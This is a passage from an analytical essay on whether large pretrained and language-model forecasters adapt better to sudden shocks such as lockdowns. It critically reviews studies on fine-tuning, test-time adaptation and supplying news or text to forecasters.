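A similar pattern appears in text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned versions of the billion-parameter language model OLMo-1B saved at successive points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) did up to 3% worse than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

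The team found that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They pretrained small models for different lengths of time, then added random noise of the same size to their weights. The noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, extra pretraining improves a model by more than it raises the damage from later changes. Beyond some point, the damage grows faster and the fine-tuned model gets worse. Smaller changes to the weights postpone that point but also limit what the model can learn from the new data.

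Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in seven-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It might appear in these models with more pretraining, or large models might be less susceptible to it.

Greater sensitivity could even help after a shock. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), heavily pretrained language models learn new features and forget old ones more readily, which would suit a lasting change better than a temporary one. The two don't go together in every model. In the ImageNet-RIB experiments, the OpenAI model learned its new images the slowest and still forgot a great deal.

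Owners can also mix old data into the new when they retrain. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that this significantly reduced forgetting in language models, as did introducing some of the target data during pretraining. A shop can keep its old sales records to replay, but it may not have a foundation model's pretraining data, because developers do not always release it. Developers cannot pretrain on data from a shock that has not happened, though simulated shocks, as in Drift-Resilient TabPFN, may be a partial substitute.

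### One shock after another

Repeated fine-tuning raises two problems. The first is forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge. For example, a model updated during a lockdown can no longer forecast a normal Saturday. The second is loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn, so that each new regime takes longer to learn than the last. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that neural networks gradually lose plasticity as training continues.

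Pretraining is a long period of earlier training, so it could in principle leave a model less able to learn something new. To study how early data affect later learning, Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small networks on images with random labels, then on images with correct ones. Even after long training, narrow networks were less accurate than identical networks trained on correct labels from the start. In wide networks, the difference almost vanished. The wide networks tended to use different internal units for the new task, while the narrow ones had to reuse units already used for the old one.

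They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters. The first half of each model's training was on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half was mostly on English. At every size, the models that started with something other than English finished with a higher error on English.

The evidence for the title's claim about large models comes from the small image networks. Harwani and Zheng trained the larger language models on more data, so those models did not have more spare capacity relative to their task. The results therefore cannot show whether size alone would remove the handicap.

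Another weakness of the language test is that models that began with English had about twice as much English training as the others. Harwani and Zheng say that the models had largely stopped improving by the end of each half, but even a small further gain from the extra English would look like harm from the other data. Their remedy was to replace 30% of the training steps with English text from later in the model's training, and its final English error fell. The replacement may have preserved the model's capacity to learn English, or it may simply have given the model more English training.

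A simpler precaution for a forecasting model that must handle several shocks is to return to the original pretrained weights before each update, instead of fine-tuning an already fine-tuned model. Carriero and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a fresh copy of MACROCAST for every month. This keeps damage from building up across updates, but each copy must relearn everything about the task from the data supplied to it.

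### Updating a forecaster for each prediction

Some methods take this further and adapt a fresh copy for every single forecast. SWIFT, which Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, developed for time series foundation models, needs no data beyond the history of the series:

1. It compares the latest stretch of the series with earlier stretches, after rescaling each so that only the shape counts. It samples 15 of the closest matches, along with what followed each one, and adds the five most recent examples.
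2. It trains small LoRA additions to the weights on these 20 examples for 15 steps. A penalty discourages forecasts far from those of the original model.
3. It compares the adapted forecast with the original one. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the final forecast gives some weight to the original.

Chen and colleagues compared SWIFT with two other kinds of update, using four foundation models and six data sets. One is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the whole training set. The other is a test-time method that freezes the forecaster and uses the ten windows before each forecast to train a small module that corrects the forecaster's inputs and outputs. The table shows how often each method beat the unmodified model across the 24 combinations of model and data set, separately for single-valued forecasts and for forecasts of the range of likely values.

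| Update method | Better single-valued forecast | Better forecast of the range |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the training set | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Test-time correction | 75.0% | 45.8% |
| SWIFT | 87.5% | 95.8% |

The weak result for ordinary fine-tuning agrees with the 30-data-set comparison. Test-time correction was less reliable than its win rate suggests. It cut the scaled error by about 3.6% on average, but it raised Moirai's error by 47% on one data set of hourly electrical transformer measurements.

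SWIFT cut the scaled error by an average of 6.4%. Most of that gain came from Australian electricity demand, where the error fell by about 23% on average, compared with about 3% on the other five data sets. Across 24 tasks from GIFT-Eval, SWIFT improved Chronos-2 by only 1.25%. An update takes about seven seconds, so computing time is not a serious obstacle for daily or monthly forecasts.

None of these figures isolates performance after a shock, and SWIFT's design suggests it would help less just after one. Every test series had at least 2,048 past observations. The method also depends mainly on old patterns. Removing the search for similar stretches reduced the improvement for Chronos-2 from 6.3% to 2.1%, while removing the most recent examples reduced it only to 5.1%. Thirty days into a lockdown, the closest match to the shop's quiet weeks might be a quiet spell before Christmas, and SWIFT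 would then train the model to expect a Christmas rush.

Recent examples do not correct this immediately, because each one needs a full forecast period that has already happened. If the shop forecasts 24 days ahead, no example has its whole outcome inside the new regime until 24 days after the shock. The final safeguard also pulls the forecast back towards the original model when the adapted copy strongly disagrees with it, which is a mistake if the copy has correctly learned something new.

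### A small model trained to adapt

Fast recovery may come from training a model to adapt rather than from broad pretraining. In *Meta-Continual Mobility Forecasting for Proactive Handover Prediction*, Mandapati (2025) tested a model with only 128,000 parameters. It predicts where a phone user will be in the next three seconds so that the mobile network can switch the phone to the right antenna in time.

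The training treats each zone of a city as a separate task. For each zone, the network takes a few training steps, and its starting weights then move part of the way towards the weights those steps produce. After many rounds, the network can adapt to a new zone in a few steps from its starting weights. In use, a detector tracks the recent prediction error. When the error is unusually high, the network takes five training steps on the last ten observations, with a penalty for moving far from its starting weights.

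The comparison network has the same basic design, but its weights stay frozen. The table gives the average error in metres around a sudden turn of more than 45 degrees.

| Time | Frozen network | Adaptive network |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 4.90 | 4.30 |
| Immediately after | 7.85 | 6.22 |
| 5 steps later | 7.10 | 5.11 |
| 10 steps later | 6.25 | 4.55 |
| 20 steps later | 5.48 | 4.38 |

Mandapati reports that the adaptive network recovered from a turn in 11 steps and the frozen one in 28. After a sudden change of speed, the reported figures are 9 and 22. These counts do not match the stated definition of recovery, a return to within 80% of the earlier accuracy. If that means an error at most 1.25 times its old level, the adaptive network had already recovered from the turn by step 5, and the frozen one would have done so soon after step 10. The errors still show that the adaptive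 network recovered faster. Ten steps after the turn, it had regained 87% of its lost accuracy and the frozen one 54%.

A frozen network is a weak baseline, though its error fell too, because its input soon consisted of positions from after the turn. A turn is also a brief event rather than a lasting change, so the old way of predicting works again once the person walks straight.

A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary network that also keeps updating. Mandapati lists one, fine-tuned at every step on the latest observations, but gives no recovery results for it. In a separate test in unfamiliar city zones, training on ten local examples reduced the ordinary network's error by 0.71 metres, from 5.38 to 4.67, and the specially trained network's by 0.75, from 4.46 to 3.71. The special training gave the network a better start but hardly made it learn faster, so much of its quick recovery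 after a turn may come from being allowed to update.

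## Whether a general model gains from being told about the shock

Every kind of updating needs data from after the shock, but news of the shock often comes earlier. If the government announces on Friday that a lockdown starts on Monday, the shop can lower its forecast over the weekend, before its takings have changed. That reduces the loss on impact, which a forecaster can't do from history alone.

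A foundation model that accepts text could use the announcement of a shock directly, while a numerical model needs someone to turn it into numbers. This may be the clearest way breadth could matter.

### Four routes for the news

News of a shock can reach a forecast in four ways:

- A person adds a column that marks the event, with 1 on days when the shop must close and 0 on all others.
- A person supplies an assumed future path for another variable, such as the number of customers allowed inside, and the model forecasts takings given that path.
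- A language model receives a written description of the event along with the sales figures.
- An agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself, searches for relevant news and then chooses or adjusts a forecaster.

A small regression can use the column or the assumed path as easily as a foundation model. But the column gives only the timing of an event, so the regression has to estimate the size of the effect from past events. Suppose closure orders reduce the shop's takings by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the average effect of m earlier orders is used to predict the effect of the next, the expected squared error is 100(1 + 1/m), which is 200 after one order and 110 after ten. If there has never been an order, the column is zero throughout the records, and the regression's weight on it can't be estimated from them.

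Breadth could help most in that case. A language model has trained on accounts of lockdowns in many places, so it may make a reasonable guess at the effect. If its guess differs from the true average effect by 5, its expected squared error is 100 + 25 = 125, the same as the regression's after four orders. But the shop's owner has also read about lockdowns elsewhere and can enter a similar guess into a small model by hand. The language model then mainly saves labour, which matters more to a chain with 10,000 shops than to a single shop.

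Comparing a general model that has the news with a small model that doesn't mixes up the value of the news with the value of the model. Suppose that in the first week of lockdown a small model has an average error of 50 without the news and 10 with it, while a general model has errors of 48 and 8. The error falls by 42 between the small model without the news and the general model with it, but 40 of that comes from the news. Most of the experiments below don't include a small model that has the news.

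### Written descriptions

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks that require information from a written text. Nearly all use real series, from fields such as energy, transport and retail, and the researchers wrote the texts by hand. One task is to forecast withdrawals from a cash machine that, according to the text, will be out of use for part of the forecast period.

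The score measures how well a forecast's range of likely values fits the outcome. It gives extra weight to the period the text concerns and penalizes impossible values. Lower scores are better. The table gives average scores for some of the models.

| Model | Received the text | All tasks | Text about the future | Text about causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | yes | 0.159 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
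| GPT-4o | yes | 0.274 | 0.121 | 0.858 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | yes | 0.290 | 0.287 | 0.525 |
| Chronos (large) | no | 0.326 | 0.379 | 0.460 |
| ARIMA | no | 0.475 | 0.350 | 0.440 |
| Moirai (large) | no | 0.520 | 0.431 | 0.438 |

Llama led because it had the text, not because it was better with numbers. The text improved its score by 67.1%, which implies that Llama would have scored about 0.48 without the text, level with ARIMA and well behind Chronos. Still, a model needs some ability to use the text. Larger language models generally gained more from it, and the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, did worse with the text than without it.

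Williams and colleagues did not give the numerical models the same information in any form. In the cash machine task, a person could set ARIMA's forecast to zero for the affected days. The results show that a language model can turn a description into numbers without help, but not that it does so better than a person using a simple model.

A real shock would also be harder to forecast. The team altered some of the series to match the text, for instance by adding a surge in electricity demand to go with a weather event. These tasks test whether a model understands a description. A lockdown announcement does not include the number of customers who will stay away, and estimating it takes knowledge of causes and effects. On tasks with text about causes, Llama's lead over Moirai was smaller than its standard error of 0.045.

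Language models also sometimes made extreme errors. GPT-4o had the best average rank of all the models, but a few huge misses, including one on a task whose text used scientific notation, raised its average score (lower is better). Williams and colleagues capped the score of such a miss at 5, so one such miss in every 50 forecasts adds about 0.1 to the average, more than half of Llama's score. For a shop that has to order stock in the first week of a lockdown, an occasional extreme error could cancel the benefit of telling the model about the lockdown.

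*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test better ways of prompting, and reports that they also work on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leakage is a greater risk for these models. The original team favoured data recorded after the training cutoffs of the models it tested, but this protects less against leakage with each new generation of models, and the tasks have been public since 2024.

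### News that helps and news that harms

The texts in that benchmark are always relevant, whereas most of the news on any given day has nothing to do with the shop. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *From News to Forecast*, tested a system that has to choose. It works in a cycle:

1. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo works out what kinds of event affect the series, then selects articles that fit.
2. The team fine-tunes Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to continue the series from recent values, the selected news, and background data such as weather and public holidays.
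3. A second agent compares the forecast errors on held-out training data with all the news of the time, looks for events that the selection missed, and revises the selection rules for the next round.

The agent kept 3,655 of 380,560 Australian articles for forecasting electricity demand. The table shows how the news changed the root mean squared error, with every figure relative to the same language model given the background data but no news. The last column gives the best of the ten other forecasting models, which also received the background data but no news.

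| Series | All candidate news | Selected news | Best other model, no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Australian dollar exchange rate | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Bitcoin price | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Californian traffic | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Without news, the language model was less accurate than the best competitor on all four series, so its general pretraining gave it no advantage in forecasting from the numbers alone. Adding unselected news made every forecast worse. With selected news, the model was clearly more accurate than the best competitor on electricity and exchange rates, and about as accurate on Bitcoin. It remained far less accurate on traffic, probably because state-level news rarely covers events on particular roads.

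Again, no task-specific model received the news, even as a simple column marking lockdowns or bushfires. The language model also needed the ordinary background data. For electricity, using news without those data gave an error only 2% lower than using the data without news, while using both cut the error by 17%.

The gains may be overstated, because the published figures come from the best selection round for each series. After the first round, the Bitcoin error was 6% higher than with no news. If Wang and colleagues chose the rounds by their test results, a real user could not have done the same. The gains may also reflect hindsight. The data end in 2022 or earlier, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 came out in 2023, so an agent that selects news from March 2020 may already have learned from its training data which stories turned out to matter.

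Some results suggest that the news helped most on unusual days. For electricity, adding news cut the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, by 17%, but cut the average percentage error only from 5.29% to 5.15%. Charts of three episodes, including a lockdown in Sydney, show forecasts with news following demand more closely than forecasts without it. But the study does not report average errors around such events or how long those errors took to fall.

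### Agents that have to find the evidence

*Dr-CiK* (2026) tests whether research agents can find useful context for themselves. In one experiment, the same Gemini-based forecaster received different kinds of context for the same tasks. Correct, relevant context roughly halved its error compared with no context. Evidence gathered and summarised by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made no measurable difference unless someone first checked or filtered it.

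This is consistent with the previous study, where unselected news hurt performance. At least in May 2026, finding the right information was a bigger obstacle than using it. Stronger agents have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

Even the halving of the error may be optimistic for a real shock. Some of the supporting evidence concerns the period to be forecast, and the benchmark includes a separate condition without such evidence because it is closer to real use. An announced lockdown can be known about in advance, but an earthquake or a sudden market crash usually can't. In those cases, an agent can help only after the event, by recognising the cause before it is clear from the numbers.

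### Assumed paths for oil prices and interest rates

The assumed-path route needs no language model. Koyuncu and colleagues used it with BISTRO, their economic version of Moirai, to forecast US inflation under the actual oil price path and under paths 3% lower, 3% higher and 9% higher. BISTRO forecast higher inflation when the assumed oil price was higher. A 3% rise had a larger effect in the medium run than a 3% fall, and the 9% rise had more than three times the effect of the 3% rise.

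The original Moirai showed no meaningful link between oil prices and inflation, so BISTRO must have learned to use this information during its further training on economic data.

But the response may not be correct. Koyuncu and colleagues present these forecasts as illustrations and do not report their accuracy or compare them with forecasts from an econometric model that received the same oil prices. A Bayesian VAR can also make such forecasts if it includes the oil price. BISTRO's advantage is that a user can add a variable without estimating a new model, which could save time in a crisis.

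The forecasts also reflect correlations in past data rather than causal effects, and for a policy shock the two can have opposite signs. Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflationary pressure, and each point of interest lowers inflation by 0.4 points. One point of pressure then leads to a rate rise of 1.5 points, which offsets 0.6 points of inflation and leaves it 0.4 points higher. The past data therefore show inflation about 0.27 points higher for each extra point of interest, although the true effect is −0.4. BIS economists acknowledge that BISTRO likewise forecasts higher inflation when the assumed interest rate is higher. A central bank that used it to test a surprise rate rise would get an effect with the wrong sign.

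The economists also gave BISTRO the actual path of inflation and had it forecast the US policy rate. When its data began in 2011, and so covered mostly years of near-zero rates, it predicted that rates would stay there, but when the data began in 1986, it predicted a sharp rise, which did happen. Old data usually slow a model's adaptation to a break, but here they included earlier periods when high inflation had led to higher rates.

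### The same information for both kinds of model

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026), in *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, gave a classical model the same extra information as the foundation models. They forecast a university's new student enrolments one year ahead, with separate series for domestic and international students. Each series had only 19 yearly figures, from 2007 to 2025.

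One source of extra information was the number of Google searches for the university's name, either smoothed over two or three years or lagged by one. The other was an index of pressure on the university, which language models scored from 0 to 100 using documents about each year. The index rose from 58 in 2019 to 95 in 2021. To avoid leakage, each forecast used only values from earlier years. The classical model was ARIMAX, a version of ARIMA with extra inputs, and the researchers refitted it every year.

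For domestic students, the index improved the Chronos-Bolt models' forecasts but made those of ARIMAX and TimesFM much worse. For international students, the search data helped some foundation models and harmed others. The best model with search data had an average error of 181 students, compared with 169 for the best model without any extra information, the small version of Moirai. ARIMAX with search data had an average error of 364, compared with 236 for the lowest-ranked model without search data.

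Some foundation models appear to have used the same information better than the classical model did. But ARIMAX had to estimate a weight for each extra input from at most 18 years of data, whereas a careful forecaster would hold those weights close to zero or set them by judgement. The role of pretraining is also unclear, because Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM rely on a separate regression to add the effect of extra inputs, and the index helped one and harmed the other. With a dozen models and so few years, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

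The pressure index may also contain hindsight. The language models that scored it, including GPT-5.4, date from 2026, so their training data cover the whole pandemic. The instructions restricted them to evidence from the year in question, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned. A score for 2020 may therefore reflect how long the disruption turned out to last, which nobody knew at the time. Avoiding this would require a language model trained only on text from before each forecast date, a textual equivalent of MACROCAST.
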